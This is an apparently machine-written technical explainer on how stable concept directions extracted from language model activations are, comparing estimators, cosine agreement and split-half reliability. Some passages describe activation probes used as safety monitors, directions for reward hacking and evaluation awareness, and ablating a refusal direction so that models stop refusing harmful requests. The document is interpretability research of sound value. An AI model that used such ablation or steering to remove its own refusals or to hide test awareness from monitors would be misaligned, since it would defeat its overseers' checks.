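# How stable are concept directions extracted from language models, and what this means for safety conclusions

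## What is a concept direction, and in what ways can an estimate of it vary?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept such as refusal, truth or honesty. They estimate it by running the model on example texts with and without the concept and computing what separates the two sets of internal states. They can use the vector to detect the concept, to push the model's behaviour towards or away from it, or to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Several well-known findings about model safety rely on such vectors. Changing the examples, prompt, random seed or method could change the vector, and the size of that change limits what the findings establish.

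### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers, called an activation, for each token position, where d is usually a few thousand. A sentence therefore has many activations, so "the model's activation" for a sentence is ambiguous unless we specify a layer and position or a way to average.

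An activation is a point in d-dimensional space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the directions in this space to sliders, with each input moving the point some way along thousands of them at once. The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that concepts correspond to such directions. An early observation behind it came from word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to single words. In these embeddings, the step from "queen" to "king" roughly equals the step from "woman" to "man".

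The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. In one of their examples, the definition decides whether a direction exists. Other researchers had trained a small network on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations identified whether a piece was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy.

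### From contrast pairs to a difference of means

Most estimates start from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts meant to differ only in the concept of interest. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs for 1,036 concepts, including honesty and deception. One set contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without accomplishing it. A language model writes a shared setup and then two stories from it, one in which an agent works towards the intended objective and one in which an agent exploits the scoring system. Repeating this over five languages and ten genres gives 1,000 stories on each side.

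The model under study then processes all the stories. At a chosen layer, the researchers average its activations over the tokens of each story (leaving out the first 50), average again over the stories on each side, and subtract:

v = μ(concept) − μ(opposite)

For example, suppose d = 2, and two texts with the concept give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 2), while their partners give (1, 0) and (1, 1). The averages are (4, 1.5) and (1, 0.5), so their difference is v = (3, 1). Subtracting within each pair first gives (2, 1) and (4, 1), which also average to (3, 1). As *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes, the two methods always give the same result when the pairs match.

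Scherbakov and colleagues treat a direction as defined by a pair of contrasted concepts, not by one concept alone. Contrasting honesty with deception may give a different vector from contrasting honesty about one's limits with overclaiming, though papers might call both "the honesty direction".

The difference of means is one of five estimators, or rules for turning activations into a direction, that recur in this literature:

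- The difference of means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.
- A linear probe is a classifier, often a logistic regression, that separates the two sets of activations; its weight vector serves as the direction.
- LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest linear edit that leaves no linear classifier able to recover the concept, and the edit supplies the direction.
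- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the axis along which the activations, or the differences between paired activations, vary most.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, in which every feature has a direction of its own.

### Detecting, steering and ablating

To detect a state, researchers score a new activation h against the direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the standard form for probes of harmfulness and dishonesty:

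s = w · h + b

Here w · h is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching numbers, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The probe raises a flag when the score is above zero. Monitors that read a model's inputs and outputs as text add delay and computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents probes as a promising alternative, since they work on activations that the model has already computed.

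Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + α v̂

The hat marks a vector scaled to length one, and α sets the strength and sign of the steering. Developers have used this method in safety assessments. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on probing and inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, which is its recognition that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering along SAE features and contrast-pair directions made the model mention this awareness less often.

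Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (v̂ · h) v̂

If the behaviour disappears, that is evidence that the model relied on this component. Steering provides weaker evidence, because a strong enough push along a merely correlated direction may also change the output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of both interventions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open chat models, they took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. They concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

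### How close is close?

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. It ignores length and depends only on the angle. In the toy case above, the two pairs taken singly give (2, 1) and (4, 1), with a cosine of 0.98. The scale is easy to misjudge, since angles open quickly as the cosine falls below one. The last column of the table supposes that an activation lies entirely along one direction, and gives the share of it that ablating the other direction would take away, which is the square of the cosine.

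| Cosine | Angle | Share removed by ablating the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 98% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 81% |
| 0.70 | 46° | 49% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 25% |
| 0.30 | 73° | 9% |
| 0.00 | 90° | 0% |

Unlike in two or three dimensions, two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their cosine is close to zero. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out this standard result. If we rotate the space so that one of the two vectors points along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other, a random vector of length one. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry, each coordinate has mean zero and each square has the same average, 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

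The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.022 for d = 2,048 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the whole distribution and finds that, at 768 dimensions, over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. In a model with d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.3 is therefore 19 standard deviations from zero. It corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, so steering one unit along one direction moves the activation 0.3 units along the other and 0.95 units perpendicular to it.

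Many published values fall in this middle range. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built vectors meant to make a model acknowledge hints planted in its prompt, one for each of four kinds of hint. In the largest model they studied, three of the four vectors had pairwise cosines between 0.49 and 0.82, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. These three vectors are clearly related but not identical.

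The 1/√d rule assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some axes than others. Directions computed from unrelated texts can therefore align for reasons unrelated to any concept. If activations effectively varied along only 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.3 would be three standard deviations from zero instead of 19.

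### Three reasons why two estimates differ

Suppose two teams publish refusal directions for the same model, and the cosine between them is 0.4. The teams may have used too few examples, they may have estimated different things, or a training procedure may have stopped at different places. We can't tell which from the cosine alone, and each problem needs a different remedy.

Sampling noise is the scatter of estimates around the direction that the estimator would return with unlimited data from the same source. Scherbakov and colleagues measured it by extracting each vector twice, from separate sets of stories. The cosine between the two versions rose from 0.39–0.47 with 8 stories per side to 0.91–0.93 with 128. This is about the improvement expected if every estimate is the true difference plus independent noise. Under that assumption, a cosine of 0.43 means that the noise is about 1.15 times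 as long as the true difference. Using sixteen times as many stories cuts the noise to a quarter of its length, which implies a cosine of 0.92.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved a general version for probes that separate examples of a concept from N randomly chosen examples. As N grows, the variance of the probe's direction falls as 1/N and the direction converges to a limit. In their theorem, however, the concept examples stay fixed and only the number of random examples grows. The limit therefore still depends on which concept examples the researcher picked, no matter how many random examples are added.

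The target itself can also change with the wording of the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for evaluation awareness, built by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that read as ordinary use. He wrote six wordings of each kind, combined them into 36 contrasts, and used the same task texts in all of them. Two directions from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had a similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Sampling noise was already very low, since the direction from a single task had a similarity of 0.9925 with the full-data direction. Adding tasks would therefore only have made the estimates of the 36 different directions more precise.

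A change of estimator can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with PCA vectors for the same concepts and found cosines from −0.54 to +0.32, even though steering with either had statistically equivalent effects on behaviour in almost every case. Some of the negative cosines may mean little, because the sign of a PCA vector is arbitrary until someone fixes it with labelled examples, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) explains. The arbitrary sign does not explain why the positive cosines are so small.

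The remaining cause of variation is randomness in fitting. A difference of means always gives the same vector for the same activations, but estimators that learn by repeated small adjustments from a random start can give different results on identical data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a method that learns one direction for the preferences that 941 users share. After 1,500 training steps, runs with different seeds agreed at an average cosine of 0.82, and the spread looked like several distinct solutions. After 10,000 steps they agreed at 0.9999, so the earlier spread came from stopping training too early. Longer training did not remove the sampling noise, and separate fits to two halves of the users, with no user in both, still agreed at only 0.372.

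More data reliably reduces only sampling noise. If estimates differ because their targets differ, researchers need to decide which contrast the concept's name refers to, or use a sample of wordings instead of a single one. If they differ because of randomness in fitting, researchers can train to convergence or use an estimator with an exact solution. If different seeds still give different answers, they can run the fit several times and report the spread.

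### Reproducible, accurate and correct

A direction can separate the two classes well and still be unstable, so good classification is weak evidence that a second sample would give the same vector. The vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues estimated from 8 stories agreed poorly with each other, but they still ranked a random held-out story with the concept above one without it 81–93% of the time. Each noisy vector keeps a component along the true difference between the classes. The rest of the vector points in directions that have little to do with that difference, so it adds noise to the scores without reversing them.

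A stable direction can still represent the wrong concept. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, estimated sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on shared topics. In one model, on Yoruba text, the direction from the most reproducible layer had an agreement of 0.943 between halves of the data. But it also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction built from sentence length alone, so it measured how long the messages were. More data from the same source would have made the direction more reproducible without making it a better estimate of sentiment.

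How much this variation matters depends on the claim. A monitor for harmful requests needs a vector that separates them from benign ones, and many vectors may do that. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe trained on a base model stayed about as accurate on that model's successors, although the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. However, on a separate set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful.

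The claim that one direction mediates refusal requires a more stable estimate, because it concerns a particular vector. If a second estimate lay at a wide angle to the first, it would be unclear which of the two the model uses. Work on truth and honesty often also compares directions with each other. A cosine of 0.3 between a truth direction from one dataset and an honesty direction from another could mean that the model represents the two concepts separately. It could equally come from estimating one concept twice from too few examples, or from using two sets of prompts that contrast different things. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how much each direction varies on its own.

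## Why do different estimators give different directions on the same data?

Two estimators can give different directions on the same activations even without sampling noise, because each has its own target direction, the one it would return with unlimited data. The targets differ mainly because the estimators treat within-class scatter (the variation among texts that all have the concept or all lack it) differently.

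### What each estimator computes

The difference of means (δ) estimates the gap between the true class averages. That gap does not depend on the scatter around those averages.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical way to build a linear classifier, does use the scatter. The within-class covariance Σ is a d × d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate around the class average, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The discriminant's weights are

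w = Σ⁻¹δ

Multiplying the difference between the class means by Σ⁻¹, the inverse covariance matrix, gives less weight to axes where activations vary widely, because that variation can easily hide a difference between the means. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, no classifier is more accurate than one that uses the resulting direction with the best threshold.

A logistic probe models the probability of the concept as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) and picks the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, its target is also a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. Otherwise the logistic formula only approximates the true probability, and the target is the w that gives the best approximation. *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026) points out that this best approximation depends on how the inputs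 are distributed. A different mix of prompts can therefore change the probe's direction, even if the relation between activation and concept stays the same.

PCA on pooled activations ignores the labels. It returns the axis of greatest variance, which is the leading eigenvector of the total covariance S. With two equally common classes,

S = Σ + ¼ δδᵀ

so the concept contributes only the second term, and a large within-class variance can outweigh it. PCA on paired differences uses the vectors dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations on the two texts of pair i. As *Geometric Evolution Maps* sets out, its target is the leading eigenvector of

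cov(d) + δδᵀ

This holds only if the researcher does not subtract the average difference first. Subtracting it removes the δδᵀ term, and the resulting direction is the axis along which the differences vary most from pair to pair. That axis may be unrelated to the concept.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, uses two more versions of PCA. One applies PCA only to activations from texts with the concept, after subtracting their average. The other pairs activations at random, scales the difference within each pair to length one, and then applies PCA. A paper that reports "the PCA direction" without further detail could mean any of these.

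There is also more than one way to average paired differences. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) divide each difference by its length before summing, so that a few long differences don't dominate. For two pairs with differences (2, 1) and (4, 1), the ordinary average points 18 degrees above the horizontal, while the normalized version points 20 degrees above it.

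A sparse autoencoder doesn't use the labels either. It approximates an activation as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where fⱼ measures how active feature j is and dⱼ is that feature's decoder vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error while a penalty keeps most of the fⱼ at zero. For given feature values, minimising the error is a least-squares regression. The decoder vector therefore approximates the average change in the activation per unit of fⱼ, with the other features held fixed. It would point along δ if one feature switched on exactly when the concept was present, independently of all the others.

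A concept usually spreads over several features, and retraining with a different seed can change the dictionary. For 17 concepts in one small Gemma model, *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports cosines of 0.51 to 0.84 for the best-matching features. Noise probably explains part of why these cosines fall below 1, since difference-of-means directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.76 in that model.

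### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose d = 2, the classes are equally common, δ = (2, 1), and Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25. On the horizontal axis, the class averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is also 2. On the vertical axis, the averages are 1 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.5. The concept therefore moves activations further horizontally, but the vertical coordinate separates the classes better.

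The difference of means lies at arctan(1/2), or 27 degrees above the horizontal. The discriminant divides each coordinate of δ by its variance:

Σ⁻¹δ = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

This vector lies at 83 degrees. For pooled PCA, ¼δδᵀ adds 1 to the horizontal variance, 0.25 to the vertical variance and 0.5 to the covariance between them. The total covariance S therefore has 5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. The angle θ of its leading eigenvector satisfies

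tan 2θ = (2 × 0.5) / (5 − 0.5)

which gives about 6 degrees.

For paired differences, the PCA direction depends on how closely the researcher matched the two texts in each pair. If the texts' deviations from their class averages are uncorrelated, cov(d) = 2Σ and the PCA direction lies at 10 degrees. If the deviations have a correlation of 0.9, it lies at 23 degrees. If they are identical, cov(d) is zero and the PCA direction is the same as δ.

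The table also gives the accuracy of a classifier that scores activations along the direction, and the highest accuracy a linear classifier can reach after the direction is ablated. Both figures assume Gaussian classes.

| Estimator | Angle | Accuracy using the direction | Best linear accuracy after ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 27° | 73% | 50% |
| Discriminant | 83° | 87% | 68% |
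| Pooled PCA | 6° | 70% | 76% |
| Paired-difference PCA, unrelated texts | 10° | 71% | 69% |

All four rows use the exact averages and covariances, so none of the disagreement is noise. The difference of means and the discriminant are 56 degrees apart (cosine 0.55) because they are correct answers to different problems. A researcher who saw that cosine in a real model might conclude that the two methods had found different concepts or that one had failed.

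The discriminant is the best direction for classifying activations, yet ablating it leaves enough information for 68% accuracy (last column). Ablating the difference of means leaves none, because it makes the two class averages equal.

### Why the best separator may not shift the concept

Suppose that turning a false statement into a true one shifts its activation by δ and changes nothing else. We can imitate that change by steering with δ. To detect truth, we want a score that changes with truth but stays steady when other things vary. The best weights for that score depend on what else varies, so they may not point along δ.

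*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains this with a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature then interferes with any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting its weights away from the unrelated feature, which also tilts them away from the truth direction. In the example above, the horizontal scatter acts as the unrelated feature. The discriminant gives the horizontal coordinate an eighth of the weight of the vertical one, although the concept moves activations twice as far horizontally as vertically.

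Steering along the discriminant would produce a different change from the concept's. Adding δ raises the discriminant's score by 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5. The shortest step that raises it by 5 is (0.15, 1.23). The probe would register this step as a full change of class, but the horizontal coordinate would move by only 0.15 instead of 2. If later layers use the horizontal coordinate, their input would barely change.

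Wu and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They built directions for 500 concepts in two Gemma models, using 144 labelled examples per concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. To measure steering, they had a language model rate the outputs from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, then combined the three ratings.

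| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference of means and the probe were equally good at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Wu and colleagues used two vectors for each SAE feature, detecting with the encoder vector, which computes the feature's activity, and steering with the decoder vector.

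The benchmark may overstate the probe's disadvantage. Wu and colleagues set the strength of each push as a multiple of the largest activation along the direction. Activations extend less far along a low-variance direction, so the probe may have received weaker pushes. Even the difference of means did not steer well compared with simply prompting the model, which scored 0.894. Still, other results also favor the difference of means over probes for steering. *The Geometry of Truth* found that difference-of-means probes classified about as well as logistic regression and had more causal influence on the model's outputs. Nguyen and Leng cite an earlier study of truthfulness in which probe weights steered much worse than activation differences.

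Using the covariance sometimes improves detection. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compared the methods on 102 combinations of six models and 17 concepts, fitting and testing them at the same layer. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.998, LDA 0.997 and the difference of means 0.965. In the 54 combinations where the difference of means reached at least 0.99, logistic regression improved the AUROC by only 0.002. In the 22 where it fell below 0.95, logistic regression improved it by 0.119. Many of these 22 involved threat severity, causation and authorisation. A linear classifier could detect those concepts almost perfectly, but scoring examples along the line between the class averages separated them poorly.

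Even so, δ is not necessarily the true concept direction, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If texts with the concept are also longer, part of δ represents length, as happened with the Yoruba sentiment direction. The argument for steering with δ assumes that the two sets differ, on average, only in the concept.

### Why "the LEACE direction" is ambiguous

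LEACE uses one direction for reading and a different one for writing. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation. With two classes, an edit that meets this condition must remove δ, the difference between the two averages. The edit can still subtract different amounts from different activations, and LEACE chooses the amounts that minimise the mean squared change.

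The paper's general formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the overall average. W = S^(−1/2) is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that their variance is one in every direction, and W⁺ reverses it. P projects onto the whitened covariance between the activations and the label. For a binary concept that is present in a share p of the texts, the covariance with the label is p(1 − p)δ. Whitening turns it into a multiple of u = Wδ, so P = uuᵀ/(uᵀu). If S is invertible, we can then use two identities:

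- W⁺u = δ
- uᵀW = δᵀW² = δᵀS⁻¹

Substituting them gives

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀS⁻¹(x − m)] / [δᵀS⁻¹δ]

The edit always subtracts a multiple of δ. The fraction sets the multiple by measuring the activation along S⁻¹δ, which is parallel to the discriminant Σ⁻¹δ. Multiplying Σ⁻¹δ by S = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ gives two terms that are both multiples of δ, so S⁻¹δ must be a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ.

An example in *LEACE* confirms the formula. It has four equally likely points: (1, 2) and (−1, 0) with the concept, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) without it. Here δ = (0, 2) and m = (0, 0), while S has variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. This gives S⁻¹δ = (−2, 2) and δᵀS⁻¹δ = 4, so the edit sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁), which matches the matrix reported in the paper. This edit moves points by a mean squared distance of 1, while setting the second coordinate to zero moves them by 2.

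In the earlier example, with δ = (2, 1), LEACE subtracts

(2, 1) × [0.1(x₁ − m₁) + 0.8(x₂ − m₂)]

Ordinary ablation of δ around the mean would use weights of 0.4 and 0.2 instead. Both edits make the class averages equal, but LEACE's mean squared change is 2.25, compared with 4.5 for ablation. LEACE subtracts a direction at 27 degrees and measures along one at 83 degrees.

A study that compares "the LEACE direction" with other directions therefore needs to specify which of these vectors it used. Algebra guarantees that the subtracted vector has a cosine of 1 with the difference of means and that the measuring vector agrees with LDA, so neither result is evidence that independent methods agree.

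The choice of measuring vector can change a causal conclusion. *LEACE* describes an experiment that erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, using either LEACE or orthogonal projection. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte without edits. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with orthogonal projection, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. Both methods remove the linear information about parts of speech, so the larger loss with orthogonal projection probably reflects damage to other information. Using only orthogonal projection would have overstated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

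The same paper shows why a classifier's weights are a poor choice for erasure. An older method fits a linear classifier, projects out its weights and repeats. On the language model BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a new classifier could still predict parts of speech better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC after complete linear erasure. Erasure makes the class averages equal, but AUROC depends on rankings, and two classes with the same average can have differently shaped distributions. An AUROC above 0.5 after erasure therefore does not prove that the edit failed.

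### How regularisation and standardising move a direction

Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights when they fit a probe. For the discriminant, a common form replaces Σ⁻¹δ with

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Increasing λ makes the variances of different axes matter less. In the two-dimensional example, the direction moves steadily from the discriminant towards the difference of means:

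| λ | Angle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83° |
| 1 | 63° |
| 4 | 43° |
| 10 | 34° |
| Very large | 27° |

When the classes are equally common, logistic regression with a very strong squared penalty also gives a short vector along δ, the difference of means, because the loss falls fastest in that direction when the weights are near zero. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect if the weights start at zero. Logistic probes in two papers therefore estimate different directions if the papers use different penalties.

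When there are fewer examples than dimensions, LDA needs some regularisation because the estimated Σ has no inverse. *Geometric Evolution Maps* fitted its probes to 400 examples in 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. A logistic probe has a related problem in this situation. If a plane separates the training examples perfectly, the unpenalised loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no finite solution. The penalty or stopping rule then helps determine the direction.

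Weak regularisation is risky because the probe divides by small variances. Suppose the example had a third coordinate, unrelated to the concept, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 100 examples per class, the two sample averages would typically differ on this coordinate by about 0.0014 by chance. Dividing by the variance of 0.0001 would give it a weight of about 14, compared with 0.5 and 4 for the coordinates that carry the concept, so the probe would point mostly along noise.

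*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that unregularised least-squares probes put much of their weight on low-variance directions whose covariance with the target was no larger than its standard error and did not recur on new prompts. Swapping activations along these directions also failed to change the model's output as it should for a genuine representation. The paper claims only that there is no reason to expect an unregularised probe to find the directions that the network uses. It doesn't claim that regularisation solves the problem.

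Standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting, changes the geometry as well. If we use the within-class standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, δ becomes (1, 2), at 63 degrees. Bringing that vector back to the original coordinates depends on its purpose:

- For steering, we multiply by the standard deviations and recover (2, 1), the difference of means.
- For scoring original activations, we divide by them and get (0.5, 4), the discriminant.
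- If we skip the conversion, we are left with a vector at 63 degrees that is neither.

The match with the discriminant is exact here because Σ is diagonal. In general, standardising ignores correlations between coordinates. It also changes what PCA finds. Standardising gives two coordinates equal variance, so if they are positively correlated, their leading component lies at 45 degrees whatever the value of δ.

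### When the estimators agree

The difference of means and the discriminant give the same direction when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that the averages differ along one of the principal axes of the scatter. LEACE's two vectors then coincide as well. Pooled PCA also gives this direction if it has the largest total variance, and paired-difference PCA does if δ is the leading eigenvector of cov(d) + δδᵀ. All these conditions hold when the activations and the paired differences each have equal scatter in all directions. Even then, an SAE feature must match the concept as described above to give the same direction.

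A large gap between the classes makes some of the estimators agree more closely, but not all. If we multiply δ by five in the example, to (10, 5), pooled PCA moves from 6 degrees to 24, close to the difference of means. The discriminant stays at 83 degrees, because its direction depends on the shape of the scatter and not on the length of δ. Agreement between PCA and the difference of means is therefore weak evidence that a probe would agree with them.

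*Geometric Evolution Maps* tested how often paired-difference PCA gives a different direction from the difference of means, using the same 102 combinations of model and concept. It fitted both estimators to the same training pairs and scored them on the same held-out texts, at two layers per combination. The median cosine between the two directions was about 0.99. The difference of means had the higher average AUROC, by 0.0071 at one layer and 0.0045 at the other, and it scored higher in all six models at both layers.

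The gap in performance correlated with the angle between the directions (Spearman's ρ = 0.841 over the 204 results). The table gives the gap as PCA minus difference of means, so negative values mean that the difference of means performed better.

| Cosine between the two directions | Results | Average gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 111 | −0.003 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 67 | −0.025 |
| Below 0.90 | 26 | −0.139 |

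Together, these rows imply an average gap of about 0.028, several times the overall figures of 0.0071 and 0.0045, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact sizes. The pattern also matches the formula for paired-difference PCA, which returns almost exactly δ when δδᵀ is much larger than cov(d), and the main direction of variation between pairs when that variation dominates.

The gap did not shrink as the training set grew from 10 to 200 pairs, which suggests that the methods estimate different directions and that PCA isn't just noisier. However, using matched pairs and a single direction favours the difference of means. The much lower cosines in the earlier comparison of difference-of-means and PCA steering vectors may come from more varied pairs, or from a version of PCA that subtracts the average difference.

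## How much does a direction change when the examples are redrawn?

Even when the estimator and the source of texts stay the same, a new set of examples gives a somewhat different direction. For a difference of means, the expected size of this change depends on the number of contrast pairs and on how much the activation differences vary from pair to pair.

### The formula for split-half agreement

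Suppose we divide 2n contrast pairs at random into two halves of n and compute a difference of means from each. We can write the activation difference of pair i as

dᵢ = δ + εᵢ

where δ is the average over all the pairs that the same source could produce, and εᵢ is the deviation peculiar to pair i. Let V be the total variance of the differences, which is the sum of their variances over all coordinates. Averaging n independent pairs leaves noise with an expected squared length of V/n. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. It therefore makes both estimates, a and b, longer, but on average adds nothing to their dot product:

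- E[a · b] = ‖δ‖²
- E[‖a‖²] = E[‖b‖²] = ‖δ‖² + V/n

The ratio of these two quantities approximates the expected cosine, or split-half agreement:

r = n / (n + k), where k = V / ‖δ‖²

The constant k measures how noisy a single pair is, and equals the number of pairs per half at which agreement reaches 0.5. With k = 30, a typical pair's difference deviates from the mean difference by about 5.5 times the mean's length. Agreement is then 0.52 with 32 pairs per half, 0.81 with 128, and 0.95 with 570.

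A published direction normally uses all 2n pairs, so it is more reliable than either half. Replacing n with 2n in the formula gives the cosine expected between two independent full-sized estimates:

2n / (2n + k) = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown correction, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910. The square root of the result is the expected cosine between the full-sized estimate and the target direction. It is higher because only one of those two vectors is noisy. For k = 30:

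| Pairs per half | Agreement between halves | Reliability of the full set | Cosine of the full-set estimate with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 570 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives the same result for unpaired examples whose activations scatter equally along all d coordinates. In that case k = 2d/ρ², where ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation along one coordinate. Its simulations matched the formula to within 0.0015.

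The formula gives an average. Individual splits vary little around it if the noise is spread over many axes, and a lot if most of the noise is in a few.

### Why a noisy direction can still classify well

In the equal-scatter case, directions estimated from different samples can classify well even when they agree poorly with each other. If a direction has an expected cosine of √r with the target, a classifier that uses it with the best threshold has an accuracy of about Φ(½ρ√r), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table applies this formula to directions estimated from 32 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions.

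| Distance between class averages (ρ) | k | Agreement between two estimates | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 0.06 | 69% |
| 6 | 228 | 0.12 | 85% |
| 10 | 82 | 0.28 | 99.6% |
| 16 | 32 | 0.50 | Almost 100% |

When ρ = 10, two estimates are 74 degrees apart, yet each classifies almost every example correctly because its noise is spread thinly over thousands of axes. Real activations vary more along some axes than others, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

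Published probes are often accurate even though their directions may be unstable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fitted probes with 2,049 parameters to 64 examples and warned that their directions could be noisy even if their accuracy was robust. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), several probes on a maze-solving network were 78–85% accurate, but their directions were unstable across random seeds.

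### Sentiment directions in three languages

Said and colleagues measured split-half agreement in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they used 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, four on each of 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement, which they averaged over 100 random splits of those fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight (28 and 32 pairs). They also trained logistic probes on the 40 pairs used to choose the layer and tested them on the remaining 60. The table gives the agreement for four models, with probe accuracy at the same layer in brackets. The texts are by native writers, and the activations come from the last token.

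| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 (98%) | 0.703 (77%) | 0.101 (63%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 (100%) | 0.762 (81%) | 0.399 (68%) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 (99%) | 0.598 (81%) | 0.185 (63%) |
| AfroLlama V1 | 0.737 (97%) | 0.589 (87%) | 0.329 (74%) |

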